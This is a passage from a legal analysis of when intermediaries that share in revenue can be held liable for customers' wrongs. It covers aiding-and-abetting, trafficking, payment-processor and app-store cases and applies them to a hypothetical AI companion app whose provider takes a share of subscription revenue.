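Civil aiding and abetting requires knowing and substantial help, but not an agreement. The leading American example is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with a man who made a fortune from burglary, and one night he killed a householder. The court held her liable for the killing, although she didn't know about it in advance. Her help consisted of years of keeping the books and typing letters for the burglary business. She had also shared in the wealth, which made it harder to believe that she didn't know where it came from.

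In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court applied the rule to technology companies. The family of a man killed in a 2017 Islamic State (ISIS) attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act. They argued that the companies had let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. The allegations included revenue-sharing systems that rewarded ISIS material, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That Internet Companies Did Not Aid and Abet ISIS*.

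All nine justices sided with the companies. They required conscious and culpable participation for liability, and doing little to keep ISIS off a platform didn't qualify (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*). In the opinion, which Reason (2023) quotes, they described the companies as transmitting information for billions of people, most of whom used the platforms for ordinary communication. The justices also knew of no duty for communications companies to cut off customers they discovered using the service for illegal ends.

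#### Google's payments

A second case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, dealt with revenue sharing more directly. YouTube places advertisements beside some videos and shares the income with the people who post them. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom ISIS attackers killed in Paris in 2015, alleged that Google had approved ISIS videos for revenue sharing and paid ISIS its share.

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of the family's claims but not the ones about revenue sharing. Those claims concerned payments to ISIS rather than information supplied by someone else, so they did not depend on what the videos showed.

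The revenue-sharing claims still failed on the merits. To hold Google directly liable, the family had to show that the payments were acts of international terrorism, which under the statute must appear intended to intimidate people or influence governments, but Google appeared to want only to make money. The aiding-and-abetting claim failed because the complaint gave no indication of how much Google had paid, so the judges couldn't conclude that its help was substantial.

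The same panel was more receptive to the *Taamneh* family. Courthouse News Service quotes Judge Christen as saying that Google's alleged review of ISIS videos for advertising helped to show that it knowingly gave assistance. The Supreme Court reversed the panel's decision. The justices noted that the complaint didn't state how much money or how many accounts were involved, so Google might have approved only one video and paid only $50.

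The Gonzalez family hadn't asked the Supreme Court to review the rulings on revenue sharing. The justices vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back in light of *Taamneh*, without deciding what Section 230 covers. They therefore didn't reject the Ninth Circuit's view that a claim about payments can fall outside Section 230, but vacating the judgment weakened the opinion as a precedent.

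It matters which way the money went. Google was allegedly paying ISIS, and money helps a terrorist group whatever the group spends it on. Under a revenue share with Penpal, the provider receives money, which doesn't help anyone harass the colleague.

The Supreme Court considered a supply chain closer to Penpal's in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels, and of failing to impose stricter rules on those dealers. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because Mexico hadn't identified particular dealers whose lawbreaking the makers had chosen to assist, and because failing to supervise independent businesses rarely amounts to aiding and abetting. The makers profited from every sale, including sales of guns that ended up in Mexico, but that wasn't enough to make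 them liable.

### Knowingly benefiting from trafficking

Congress went further for human trafficking. Since 2008, victims have been able to sue anyone who knowingly benefits from participating in a venture that the person knew or should have known had engaged in trafficking, even if the person committed no crime.

The leading case on suppliers is the Seventh Circuit's *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2023). G.G. ran away from home at thirteen, and a trafficker advertised her on Backpage, a website for classified advertisements. Salesforce sold Backpage software for managing and marketing to its customers. It stood as far from G.G. as a provider stands from the colleague, with a website and a direct wrongdoer in between. The court held that a victim must show four things:

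1. A venture broke the criminal law against trafficking.
2. The defendant knew or should have known that it had.
3. The defendant participated in the venture.
4. The defendant knowingly benefited from participating.

The benefit was the easiest element to show. The judges held that Salesforce only had to be aware that it was benefiting, and rejected its argument that Backpage's payments had to be made because Salesforce had helped with trafficking. After the case returned to the trial court, the Northern District of Illinois accepted more than $1.4 million in contract income as enough in *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2026), and Salesforce didn't contest the point. That income, earned over five years, was less than half of one percent of the roughly $346 million that Backpage took in between January 2013 and May 2015 alone. The first contract was for 56 software licences and some data storage.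 A small, ordinary fee can therefore count as a benefit, just as a large percentage of revenue can.

The knowledge requirement was also easy to meet. It was enough that Salesforce should have known what Backpage was doing, even if it didn't know about G.G. herself. State attorneys general had publicly accused the website of being a hub for trafficking, and Salesforce's hometown newspaper had published at least 400 articles about it. The Seventh Circuit compared Salesforce to a builder who improves a brothel for a prostitution ring without meeting any of the victims.

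Participation was harder to show. The judges assumed that selling off-the-shelf software, like delivering a pizza, wouldn't count. G.G. alleged a much closer relationship, in which Salesforce repeatedly consulted Backpage about its needs and tailored its support to help the business grow. The court allowed the case to proceed on those allegations.

The 2026 ruling shows more clearly where routine support ends. The Northern District of Illinois said that helping a customer with a question about a particular feature isn't participation. But Salesforce staff had allegedly spent several days finding a way for Backpage to identify past customers for targeted marketing. Salesforce had also paid another firm to help Backpage install new software, and had helped Backpage copy its data to the Netherlands. The judge let the claim continue.

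Judge Kirsch, who dissented in 2023, thought the rule could reach nearly every company that did regular, personalised business with Backpage after the public accusations. Eric Goldman, a law professor, makes a similar objection in *Salesforce Still Can't Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims* (2026). He points out that courts had consistently found Backpage not liable for its users' advertisements during the relevant period. Suppliers would have had to judge the legality of a customer's business before the courts had done so, and with less information. This is a serious objection to a duty based on what a supplier "should have known", but it has less force against a supplier whose employees were discussing criminal investigations of the customer, as G.G. alleges Salesforce's employees were.

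#### Benefit, policing and Section 230

Salesforce also argued that Section 230 protected it because the harm came through advertisements written by other people. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, and so did the Fifth Circuit in *A.B. v. Salesforce Inc* (2024), a case brought by other victims. Both courts looked at the duty Salesforce had allegedly broken, and a duty not to benefit knowingly from a trafficking venture doesn't depend on publishing anything.

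The Fifth Circuit contrasted this with claims that would require a company to monitor, alter or remove other people's content, which Section 230 does bar. In 2008, for example, it rejected a claim that the social network MySpace should have had better safeguards against sexual predators. So where Section 230 applies, a victim may do better to claim that a company profited from a venture than that it failed to police one. Whether Section 230 applies to AI providers depends on the unsettled question of whether a model's answers count as someone else's content.

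Goldman (2024) objects in *The Fifth Circuit's Campaign to Undermine Section 230 Is Making Progress* that victims can now get around a website's Section 230 protection by suing its suppliers. Backpage itself had successfully relied on Section 230 in 2016. Partly in response, Congress amended the statute in 2018 to allow more trafficking claims.

#### Hotels and their royalties

Hotel cases show how courts treat a supplier that takes a percentage of revenue. In *Doe v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit defined participation as taking part in "a common undertaking or enterprise involving risk and potential profit". The court dismissed the claims against the hotel franchisors because the victims hadn't shown that the franchisors took part in a common undertaking with the traffickers. It did so even though a revenue share seems to fit the definition well, since the recipient earns more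 when the business succeeds and less when it fails.

In January 2026 a Florida judge applied this test to Wyndham, which collected fees from a franchised hotel where a woman said she had been trafficked. Lathrop GPM's *Florida Federal Court Dismisses TVPRA Beneficiary Liability Claim* reports that the judge wanted evidence of participation beyond shared revenue. Buchalter (2026) summarises a later ruling in the same case, in which the court added that "observing something is not the same as participating in it". Buchalter (2026) also reports that another judge dismissed direct claims against franchisors in May under the Seventh Circuit's test. The difference between the two tests may therefore matter less for franchisors than their wording suggests.

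Some victims have done better by arguing that the franchisor controlled the hotel and was vicariously liable for it. The claim against Wyndham in Florida continued on that basis. So did one in Washington State, according to Lathrop GPM's *Washington Federal Court Allows TVPRA Claims to Proceed Against Hotel Franchisor*. But in Ohio, Choice Hotels won because it had too little control over its franchisees, according to *Summary Judgment Victories for Choice Hotels International, Inc*, by its lawyers at Baker Donelson. The franchisors received royalties in all these cases, but the evidence of control varied.

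The companies that run the hotels are more likely to be held liable. Buchalter's *A.G. v. Northbrook Industries, Inc* (2026) describes a March decision in which the Eleventh Circuit held that renting a room isn't participation in trafficking, even if the hotel knows about it. Participation requires "something more". Staff at one hotel allegedly let minors back into rooms without identification, and managers at another gave a known offender adjacent rooms and limited the cleaning. The court thought a jury could find that the hotels had gone beyond ordinary service.

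In January, a judge drew a comparable line between two banks. The judge dismissed the claims of Jeffrey Epstein's victims against Bank of New York Mellon but let a knowing-benefit claim against Bank of America proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNY Gets Epstein Suit Dismissed, BofA Continues to Face Claims* (2026). Courthouse News Service's *BofA and Epstein* (2026) reports that the claim survived partly because of allegations that Bank of America had provided "non-routine services".

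A defendant may be liable even if it made no money. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein report that in February 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied a 2022 amendment to conduct that predated it. The amendment covers people who try to benefit from trafficking and fail. A provider entitled to a share of an app's revenue might therefore face a claim even if the app earned nothing, provided that the provider had participated in the venture.

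### Applying the rules to Penpal

Suppose Penpal's provider takes 20 percent of subscription revenue, sells the same model to thousands of other deployers, and sees only Penpal's monthly sales figures. The colleague would probably lose under all five rules.

| Rule | Why her claim would probably fail | What would help her most |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | The share is of revenue, not profits | The provider co-owns the business, and Penpal itself wronged her |
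| Franchising | The provider doesn't control how Penpal handles abuse | The provider runs Penpal's moderation |
| Conspiracy | The price is normal and most use is lawful | The provider knowingly charges extra for criminal use |
| Aiding and abetting | The provider offers everyone the same service | The provider knowingly gives the man specific help |
| Trafficking statute | Nobody trafficked her | Nothing, unless Congress passes a similar law on harassment |

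Replacing the revenue share with a token fee or a flat fee would not help her. It might remove some useful evidence, because a special percentage on an abusive tier is easier to explain to a jury than a bill for several billion tokens.

Her case would be stronger if she sent the transcripts to the provider and it kept serving the man. The provider would then know whom it was helping, and its model would be writing new material for him, which is more than Twitter did for ISIS. A court might still see this as ordinary service to one customer among many. Her case would be even stronger if the provider's staff had adjusted the model at Penpal's request to make imitations of real people more convincing, knowing how subscribers like him used them.

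The trafficking statute would matter if criminals used Penpal's characters to win teenagers' trust and then sold the teenagers for sex. The victims would first have to show that Penpal's business had itself broken the law, perhaps by knowingly keeping the traffickers as customers. Suppose it had, and newspapers had reported the problem for two years. A provider that took 20 percent of Penpal's revenue but sold it only standard API access could argue that it hadn't participated. A provider that charged by the token might have earned much less, but it would have a weaker defence if its engineers had spent those two years helping Penpal find and keep subscribers.

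## What duties have payment processors been given?

Payment companies earn money much as an AI provider with a revenue share would. Several companies take a percentage of each card payment, whether or not the sale is legal. American courts have disagreed about when these companies are liable for the sales they process, but regulators and card networks have required some of them to police merchants.

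### Who earns what on a card payment

When a Penpal subscriber pays $10 by card, the money goes from the *issuing bank*, which issued the card, to the *acquiring bank*, which accepts card payments for Penpal. A *network* such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks and sets rules for both. Most merchants reach the acquiring bank through a *processor*, which signs them up and submits their sales.

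The issuing bank gets 1.60 to 1.90 percent of the price plus 10 cents on most sales, according to a merchant's complaint in *Pattis Pitas, LCC v. Wells Fargo Merchant Services, LCC* (2021). Suppose Penpal pays 2.9 percent plus 30 cents in total, or 59 cents on each subscription. At a rate of 1.65 percent plus 10 cents, the issuing bank gets 26.5 cents, and the network, acquiring bank and processor divide the other 32.5 cents.

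If the man with the transcripts subscribes for a year, the payment companies earn $7.08 from him, while a provider with a 20 percent share earns $24. The payment companies' cut is much smaller, but it also comes out of revenue rather than profit, and it doesn't depend on what he types.

### Visa's cut and Visa's control

Perfect 10, a magazine that published photographs of models, found that foreign websites were selling copies of its pictures. It repeatedly sent Visa, MasterCard and several banks and processors notices naming the websites. The companies admitted receiving some of the notices but did nothing. Perfect 10 sued them, and in 2007 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to uphold the dismissal.

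Smith (2007) wrote for the majority in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Visa International Service Association* that the infringement consisted of copying, altering, displaying and distributing the pictures. The pictures never passed through the payment companies' systems, and a website could keep infringing without card payments, for example by giving the pictures away and selling advertising. Card payments made infringement more profitable and therefore more common, but the majority thought this effect was too indirect to be a material contribution.

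Vicarious liability required both control over the infringement and a direct financial benefit from it, and Perfect 10 failed to show control. The payment companies' rules let them cut off merchants who broke the law, but the majority concluded that "the mere ability to withdraw a financial carrot" didn't amount to control. The court therefore didn't decide whether a fee on every infringing sale is a direct financial benefit.

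Judge Kozinski, who dissented, had no doubt that the companies profited, since they "take a cut of virtually every sale of pirated material". But he didn't think the cut was enough to make them liable, so he also relied on their contracts, which let them order a merchant to remove stolen pictures or leave the network. An electricity company also profits from a pirate's business and could cripple it by switching off the power, but it generally has no right to disconnect a customer for breaking the law. A provider whose usage policy lets it cut off deployers has the kind of right Kozinski relied on.

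Even the majority's reasoning would protect a provider less than it protected Visa. The man's transcripts did pass through the provider's system, because its model wrote them. The majority contrasted Visa with the file-sharing service Napster, which could block users from the place where the copying happened. A provider that can refuse a request before its model answers is more like Napster than Visa, however it charges. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* has since narrowed contributory liability, but it did not change the test for vicarious liability.

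### Higher fees for risky merchants

In 2010 a federal judge in New York let a similar claim go ahead. TheBagAddiction.com had sold counterfeit Gucci handbags. Gucci sued Frontline and Woodforest, which processed the site's card payments, and Durango, which had introduced the site to them. Durango advertised that it could find card processing for "high risk" merchants, including sellers of "replica" goods.

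Frontline allegedly charged such merchants higher fees. Proskauer's *Credit card services firms with knowledge of sales of infringing merchandise may* (2010) lists this among the allegations bearing on whether the companies knew about the counterfeits. A Woodforest employee had also reviewed the website and made a test purchase. Both processors handled *chargebacks*, payments that customers dispute, and received descriptions of the bags and complaints about their quality. According to Younger's *Gucci America, Inc. v. Frontline Processing Corp* (2011), the court found Frontline's part in the chargebacks the most significant evidence of its knowledge.

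The judge thought the processors also had enough control. One of the website's operators said that customers paid by card about 99 percent of the time, and that the seller shipped no bag until the card company approved the charge. The judge distinguished Perfect 10's case because someone can copy a photograph without paying for it, while this seller wouldn't send a handbag without payment.

The processors had collected fees on more than $500,000 of counterfeit sales, but the judge dismissed Gucci's vicarious liability claim. Trademark law required something like a partnership between the processors and the website, and providing services the website needed didn't create one. Their percentage fee helped show that the processors had an interest in the sales, but it didn't make them partners.

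A higher fee is harder to interpret than an ordinary one. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2020), explained in a complaint against another processor, Complete Merchant Solutions, that card networks charge extra when a merchant's customers dispute many payments, and that a bank or processor that can't pass on those charges may lose money. A processor that charges 6 percent instead of 3 may only be covering that risk. But the company's co-founder had testified that high-risk work brought "a lot larger margin". Extra profit looks more like the inflated rent in *Lauria*.

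In *Payment Service Providers May Be Liable for Counterfeit Website Sales*, Goldman called the decision terrible. He argued that if a service counts as a means of infringement whenever the infringer can't operate without it, the infringer's water company and landlord could be liable too. He also feared that payment companies would start controlling the businesses they serve and become "cops on the Internet beat".

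### Fleites and Pornhub

When Serena Fleites was a child, her boyfriend coerced her into sending him nude videos of herself and uploaded them to Pornhub without her knowledge, according to her lawsuit. In 2021 she sued Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, and Visa, which handled some of its payments. A similar lawsuit by the colleague would be against both Penpal and its payment companies.

In July 2022 Judge Cormac Carney let Fleites's conspiracy claim against Visa proceed. The Washington Times (2022) reports that he thought Visa could be liable even if it didn't know of Fleites or the people who had trafficked her. He relied on her allegation that Visa knew MindGeek was making money from child sexual abuse material and kept processing payments. But he also wrote, according to VICE, that Fleites "simply has no basis for claiming Visa directly participated" in the trafficking that harmed her. Within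 a week Visa stopped MindGeek's advertising business from accepting Visa cards, and Visa's chief executive cited the ruling as the reason.

The case later passed to Judge Wesley Hsu, who was less receptive at first. Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he dismissed all the claims against Visa and rejected conspiracy liability for passive commercial conduct. The plaintiffs then filed a new complaint alleging that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment while knowing that illegal content was widespread there. Their lawyer says Visa excused MindGeek from its usual standards because of the volume of payments MindGeek generated.

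On 9 July 2026, Hsu let this version's federal trafficking claim and California unfair competition claim go ahead but permanently dismissed its civil conspiracy claim, according to Payments Dive. Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* reports that he thought the new allegations went beyond a routine commercial relationship. That month he also denied Visa's request to sanction the plaintiffs' lawyers. In the same case, the court's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) dismissed the claims against Colbeck Capital Management, an investment firm, and its affiliates.

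More than five years after Fleites sued, no court has decided whether Visa did what she alleges. The same judge has ruled on two complaints, both of which described the same Visa fees on Pornhub's payments. The second complaint did better because it alleged that Visa had bent its rules for a lucrative customer. Kozinski drew a similar distinction in 2007, when he wrote that Perfect 10 alleged "far more than the ordinary credit card/merchant relationship".

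### The FTC's rule on substantial assistance

The FTC enforces US consumer protection law and doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. Its Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids anyone from giving substantial assistance to a telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is deceiving people. The agency can also act against other unfair business practices.

It used both powers in September 2026 against Nuvei, a Canadian processor. In its press release on the settlement, the FTC alleged that Nuvei processed more than $30 million for Reimage, a fraudulent technical support business, between 2017 and 2023. Nuvei's underwriters had called Reimage "very bad". According to the FTC's account in Brownell (2026), staff also showed the chief operating officer evidence of the scam, but the officer pressed them to process more of Reimage's payments.

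Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million for consumers, screen new merchants, monitor existing ones, and investigate those with too many chargebacks. At a 5 percent fee, it would have earned $1.5 million on Reimage's $30 million, less than a third of the settlement, which also covered other merchants.

Ferguson and Meador (2026), the agency's two commissioners, argue in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* that any processor willing to take on unproven merchants will eventually serve a dishonest one, however careful the processor is. If that alone made processors liable, they would refuse new and risky businesses, including honest ones. The commissioners would therefore hold a processor liable only if it knew of the fraud, should have known, or avoided finding out.

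This standard allows for a duty to police, since a processor that never checks its merchants for fraud may be one that should have known about it. A processor can also be liable for ignoring what it finds. The FTC has treated processors' disregard of their own written policies on fraudulent merchants as unfair, and it alleged that Nuvei ignored its policies when the business was profitable. By analogy, a provider with a strict usage policy would risk liability if its staff ignored the policy for deployers that paid well.

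The settlements can also create duties that last for years. Paddle, which sold software for other companies and took the payments itself, settled similar charges over Reimage for $5 million in 2025. The proposed order requires it to screen and monitor its clients and report on their transactions to its own payment suppliers (FTC, 2025). In May 2026 the FTC announced that a court had imposed a $6.5 million sanction on another processor and two of its operators for breaking a 2015 order (Orrick, *Court imposes $6.5M sanction on payment processor for allegedly enabling high-risk merchants*, 2026).

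### The networks' own rules

Most of the routine policing comes from contracts. Ferguson and Meador describe what the networks require of acquiring banks and their processors before and after they accept a merchant:

- They must find out who the merchant is and what it sells.
- They must check it against a list of merchants that have already been excluded for misconduct.
- They must watch for deception and illegal conduct, including unusual numbers of chargebacks.
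- They must cut off merchants that break the rules and report the reason to the network.

The networks can impose costly penalties on processors that ignore these rules. According to the FTC's complaint, Visa made First Data, a large processor, pay $18.7 million in 2014 over one group of its merchants and barred it from signing up high-risk merchants until it passed a forensic audit.

The acquiring bank and the processor have the job of vetting Penpal because they decide whether it can take cards at all. These duties don't come from taking a share of each sale. If they did, the bank that issued the man's card would have the strongest duty to look into Penpal, since it keeps 26.5 of the 59 cents on the $10 subscription, very likely more than any other company in the chain.

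Some of the rules concern particular kinds of content. In 2021 Mastercard announced requirements for websites that sell adult material, which the banks that connect these websites to its network must enforce. A website must verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in material, and check the material before publishing it. It must also deal with complaints about illegal or nonconsensual content within seven business days, and let anyone shown in material ask for its removal.

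The last requirement would help the colleague more than anything in *Perfect 10* or *Gucci*. It gives a right to somebody who isn't a customer of the website or Mastercard, and she wouldn't need to prove that either company had taken part in a wrong. But Mastercard can change the rule, because it wrote it.

### What happened when payment companies acted

Pressure from payment companies can work quickly. After the *New York Times* reported on child sexual abuse material on Pornhub in December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there. Within days Pornhub removed every video from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its library. This happened before Fleites sued the following June.

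But similar pressure in 2025 affected a great deal of lawful fiction. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop supporting stores that sold games about rape and incest. In July, Valve, which runs the game store Steam, banned content that might breach the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of adult games.

A smaller store, itch.io, went further and hid all its adult games and other adult works from search without warning their creators. Some were free, so no payment company had earned anything from them. A week later, itch.io began to list the free ones again while it looked for processors willing to handle payments for the rest.

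Nobody would take responsibility for the decision. Mastercard said that it hadn't evaluated any game or demanded restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that it had asked to talk to Mastercard, but Mastercard had dealt with the processors and their banks instead. Valve said the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. A developer whose game was removed could complain to Valve, but Valve was following rules that it hadn't written and couldn't get Mastercard to discuss.

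The case closest to Penpal is Civitai, a website where people share AI models for making images. Some users had shared models trained to depict a particular person, and others used these to make pornography of real women. Under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai tightened its rules and in May 2025 banned models of real people. Its card processor still left that month, unwilling to support a site with AI-generated explicit material. Civitai turned to other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency.

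The ban on real people addressed a serious wrong, and it would have helped someone like the colleague. But the processor also objected to explicit images of imaginary people, which may wrong nobody. The ban didn't remove the models from the internet. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that summer that users had moved thousands of them to another host, Hugging Face.

### Is the cure worse than the misuse?

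The majority in *Perfect 10* had warned that card companies facing liability might refuse to finance "purchases that are more legally risky", and that a business could send false notices to get a competitor cut off. A processor that drops a lawful merchant loses a few percent of that merchant's sales, while one that keeps an unlawful merchant may face lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity. If it can't cheaply tell the two apart, it will drop both. The lawful merchant and its customers bear most of the loss but have no say in the decision.

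A brand-damage rule makes this worse because it lets a network act on what people find offensive as well as what is illegal. An AI provider can write its usage policy just as freely, so a duty to enforce that policy could require it to suppress lawful speech. A duty limited to serious wrongs against identifiable people would avoid some of this.

In August 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It instructs federal bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" to discourage banks from serving customers, and to look for institutions that have turned people away because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Decisions about customers are supposed to be based on an individual, objective assessment of risk. The order is addressed to government agencies, so it gives a game developer no right to force a payment network to process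 its payments.

The government hasn't followed this principle consistently. Thirteen months later, the FTC's proposed order banned Nuvei from serving anyone who sells technical support by telemarketing, honest or not. There is a practical argument for such bans when fraud is common in a trade and checking each seller is expensive, but the same argument leads a processor to drop every adult game.

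Defenders of policing by payment companies can reply that victims often have nobody else to turn to. Kozinski pointed out that the websites selling Perfect 10's pictures were beyond the practical reach of American courts but were vulnerable because they needed to get paid. The FTC makes the same case about foreign scammers. This reply still holds after the events of 2025, because a processor can cut off a scam it knows about without banning a genre of games. But those events suggest that a processor's duty should depend on knowledge and specific evidence of harm, and that the people affected should have some way to appeal.

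### What carries over to model providers

An AI provider has a contract with the deployer and can cut it off, just as a payment processor can with a merchant. Both can learn about misconduct through their own checks, and charging a risky customer a high price can make either look complicit. None of this requires a revenue share. Nuvei would have had just as much reason to drop Reimage if it had charged the company a flat $10,000 a month.

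The largest difference between a payment processor and a model provider is how precisely each can act. A processor can see which merchant made a sale and for how much, but usually not what Penpal's character wrote. If it wants to stop the man, its main option is to threaten to cut off the whole app, including its 98,000 harmless subscribers. A provider's model handles each message separately, so the provider can at least in principle refuse one request and answer the next. The provider therefore has a better way to police use than a processor does, which weakens the over-removal objection, though filters can also block lawful conversations.

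Penpal could also change its model more easily than its card network. A merchant that loses both Visa and Mastercard has few ways to sell to the public, so it has strong reason to follow their rules and can be badly hurt by their mistakes. A deployer dropped by one model provider can try several others or download a model and run it itself. A provider's mistakes therefore do less damage than a card network's, but its bans also stop less misuse.

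Finally, the wrong done to the colleague wouldn't show up in payments. Chargebacks help expose fraud because the victim is the customer and wants the money back. The man who imitated her got what he paid for, and she has no charge to dispute. The sales figures that come with a revenue share wouldn't reveal him either. To learn what happened to her, the provider would have to examine what its model wrote or give people outside the app a way to complain.

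## What duties have app stores and online marketplaces been given?

If the man with the transcripts subscribes to Penpal on an iPhone, Apple also takes part of his $10. At a 30 percent commission, it keeps $3, compared with $2 for a provider with a 20 percent share. That $3 is about five times what all the payment companies earned in the earlier example. Unlike a card network, an app store also examines each app before listing it and can remove it later. It therefore takes a share of revenue and does some of the checking that a duty to police would require.

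### What the commission pays for

Apple's standard commission on apps and digital goods has long been 30 percent, or 15 percent for developers that earn less than $1 million a year. Google charged about the same until March 2026, when it announced that it would lower its main rate to 20 percent in stages and charge separately for use of its payment system.

Apple's rate is in dispute. In a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, a court ordered Apple to let developers send customers to other payment methods. Apple complied but charged up to 27 percent on those purchases too, and the judge held it in contempt. Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours* reports that Apple has since offered 15 percent to satisfy an order to cut its charges. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's challenge to the contempt ruling in January 2027, according to AppleInsider's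 *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027* (2026).

The dispute shows that Apple doesn't regard the commission as a fee for handling payments, since it wants a percentage even when another company handles them. It has defended the charge partly by citing its review of apps for malware, fraud and offensive content. An Apple executive testified in the Epic trial in 2021 that about 500 people reviewed some 100,000 submissions a week. If each worked 40 hours, they spent an average of about 12 minutes on each submission.

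A store that justifies a high price by its inspections leads people to expect that it inspects with reasonable care, as a garage has a duty to do when it charges for a safety inspection. But that expectation comes from the inspection and what the store says about it, rather than from its commission. Apple also reviews free apps that bring it no commission, and their users rely on the review just as much. A 12-minute check before listing also can't reveal what one of Penpal's subscribers will type six months later.

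American courts distinguish between a promise to a particular person and a general effort to police a service. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs, and a Yahoo employee told her the company would remove them, but it didn't. Section 230 shields online services from liability for other people's content. The Ninth Circuit held that it barred her claim that Yahoo had handled the removal carelessly, but not a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise. If a provider told the colleague that it would close the man's account and then left it open, she might have a similar claim, regardless of how the provider charged Penpal.

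A victim may have a weaker claim when it rests on a store's general advertising. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a suit in which plaintiffs accused Google of falsely advertising its store as safe while offering apps used in cryptocurrency scams. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs amend them.

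### The cashier's cage

In 2021, players of "social casino" apps sued Apple, Google and Meta in the most direct test of whether taking a commission changes a store's legal position. These apps imitate slot machines. Players start with some free chips and, when they run out, can wait for more or buy them. DoubleDown Casino, for example, sold packages of chips for up to $499.99 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). Players who win receive more chips, which they cannot exchange for money.

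Edelson PC's *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response Brief* (2026), written by the players' lawyers, estimates that people spend $6 billion a year on the chips. One app takes in about $400 million, and the stores' 30 percent share of that is $120 million. One plaintiff says he lost about $220,000.

The players say the stores do more than publish the games. A player on an iPhone can buy chips only through Apple, which collects the money, keeps its cut and sends the rest to the developer. Edelson PC compares this to running the cashier's cage in a casino.

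In 2022 Judge Edward Davila divided the case into three theories. He held that Section 230 protected the stores from claims about promoting the casinos and about helping their developers increase revenue, but not from claims about processing the payments. The result is a little strange because it protected the stores' tailored help but not their routine service. Under the trafficking statute, Salesforce's tailored help for Backpage exposed it to liability, and it would probably have been safe if it had provided only routine service.

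The Ninth Circuit dismissed the first appeals in May 2024 without deciding whether Davila was right, because he had ruled on theories rather than particular claims. He took up the question again in September 2025, in *In Re* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). By then the Ninth Circuit had said in *Calise v. Meta* that courts in such cases must consider whether the duty at issue comes from the defendant's role as a publisher, and whether it would force the defendant to monitor other people's content. Davila read *Calise* to mean that a claim falls within Section 230 if the answer to either question is yes.

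On the source of the duty, Davila treated payment processing as a general business activity, like hiring workers or paying taxes, and wrote that it "is not an act of publishing". The gambling laws would apply equally to PayPal or Stripe, neither of which is a publisher.

Whether the duty would require monitoring was a harder question. The stores said that they could know which payments to refuse only by checking which app each came from. Davila accepted that this might be true if they kept processing payments, but said they could stop and leave developers to use outside processors. He recognised that stopping could cost each store millions or even billions of dollars in commissions, but in his view a duty requires monitoring only when a company has no other way to comply.

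Under that reasoning, a duty attached to money may not lead to policing. The claims survived because the stores could comply without looking at a single app. If a court told Penpal's provider not to take a share of revenue from abuse, the provider could replace its 20 percent share with a per-token fee that brings in the same $200,000 a month, and its model would go on writing the man's transcripts.

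The payment theory may not apply to such a provider, because Penpal collects the subscriptions and then pays the provider. The same question would arise if Apple let outside companies sell casino chips and then billed the developers for 15 percent. A court would have to decide whether the wrong was handling the players' money or receiving part of it.

### Is a commission a stake in the bet?

Much of the players' case failed even after it got past Section 230. Many states let people recover gambling losses from the "winner", but Davila held that in most of them a winner has to risk losing something on the game. The stores collected their 30 percent when a player bought chips, regardless of how the spins turned out. The players replied that the stores' future income did depend on the spins, because lucky players buy fewer chips later. Davila found that link too remote and speculative.

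The racketeering claims failed partly because the stores took no part in directing the casinos and were "at best" passive contributors. The California claims failed because California's courts have refused since the nineteenth century to settle gambling disputes.

Kentucky was the exception. In 2020 its Supreme Court had reinstated a judgment of about $870 million against the owners of PokerStars, an online poker site that took a percentage of the bets, although the company put its revenue from Kentucky players at only about $18 million. The court held that "winners" include people who take "any portion of the amount lost", even if they risked nothing. Davila thought a 30 percent cut of chip sales could plausibly meet that definition, and let the Kentucky claims against Google and Meta continue.

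Of the American rules considered so far, Kentucky's comes closest to making a company liable just for taking a percentage. But it applies to gambling, and other states have read similar statutes more narrowly. Kentucky's rule also returns money to the people who lost it and doesn't require anyone to monitor the gambling.

The claims under state consumer protection laws also mostly survived, including claims against Apple under seven states' laws. Davila noted that the parties had barely argued some of the main issues, such as whether an illegal transaction that deceives nobody breaks these laws. He also assumed that the games were illegal gambling, because the stores hadn't yet contested that. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2018 that a similar game was illegal in Washington State.

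### Apple's bookshop argument

The stores appealed again. In its brief, Apple (2026) argues that publishers and bookshops have always collected money for a work, kept a cut and paid the rest to its creator. It also argues that if Section 230 protects Apple when it distributes a game for free, nothing in the statute removes that protection when it charges.

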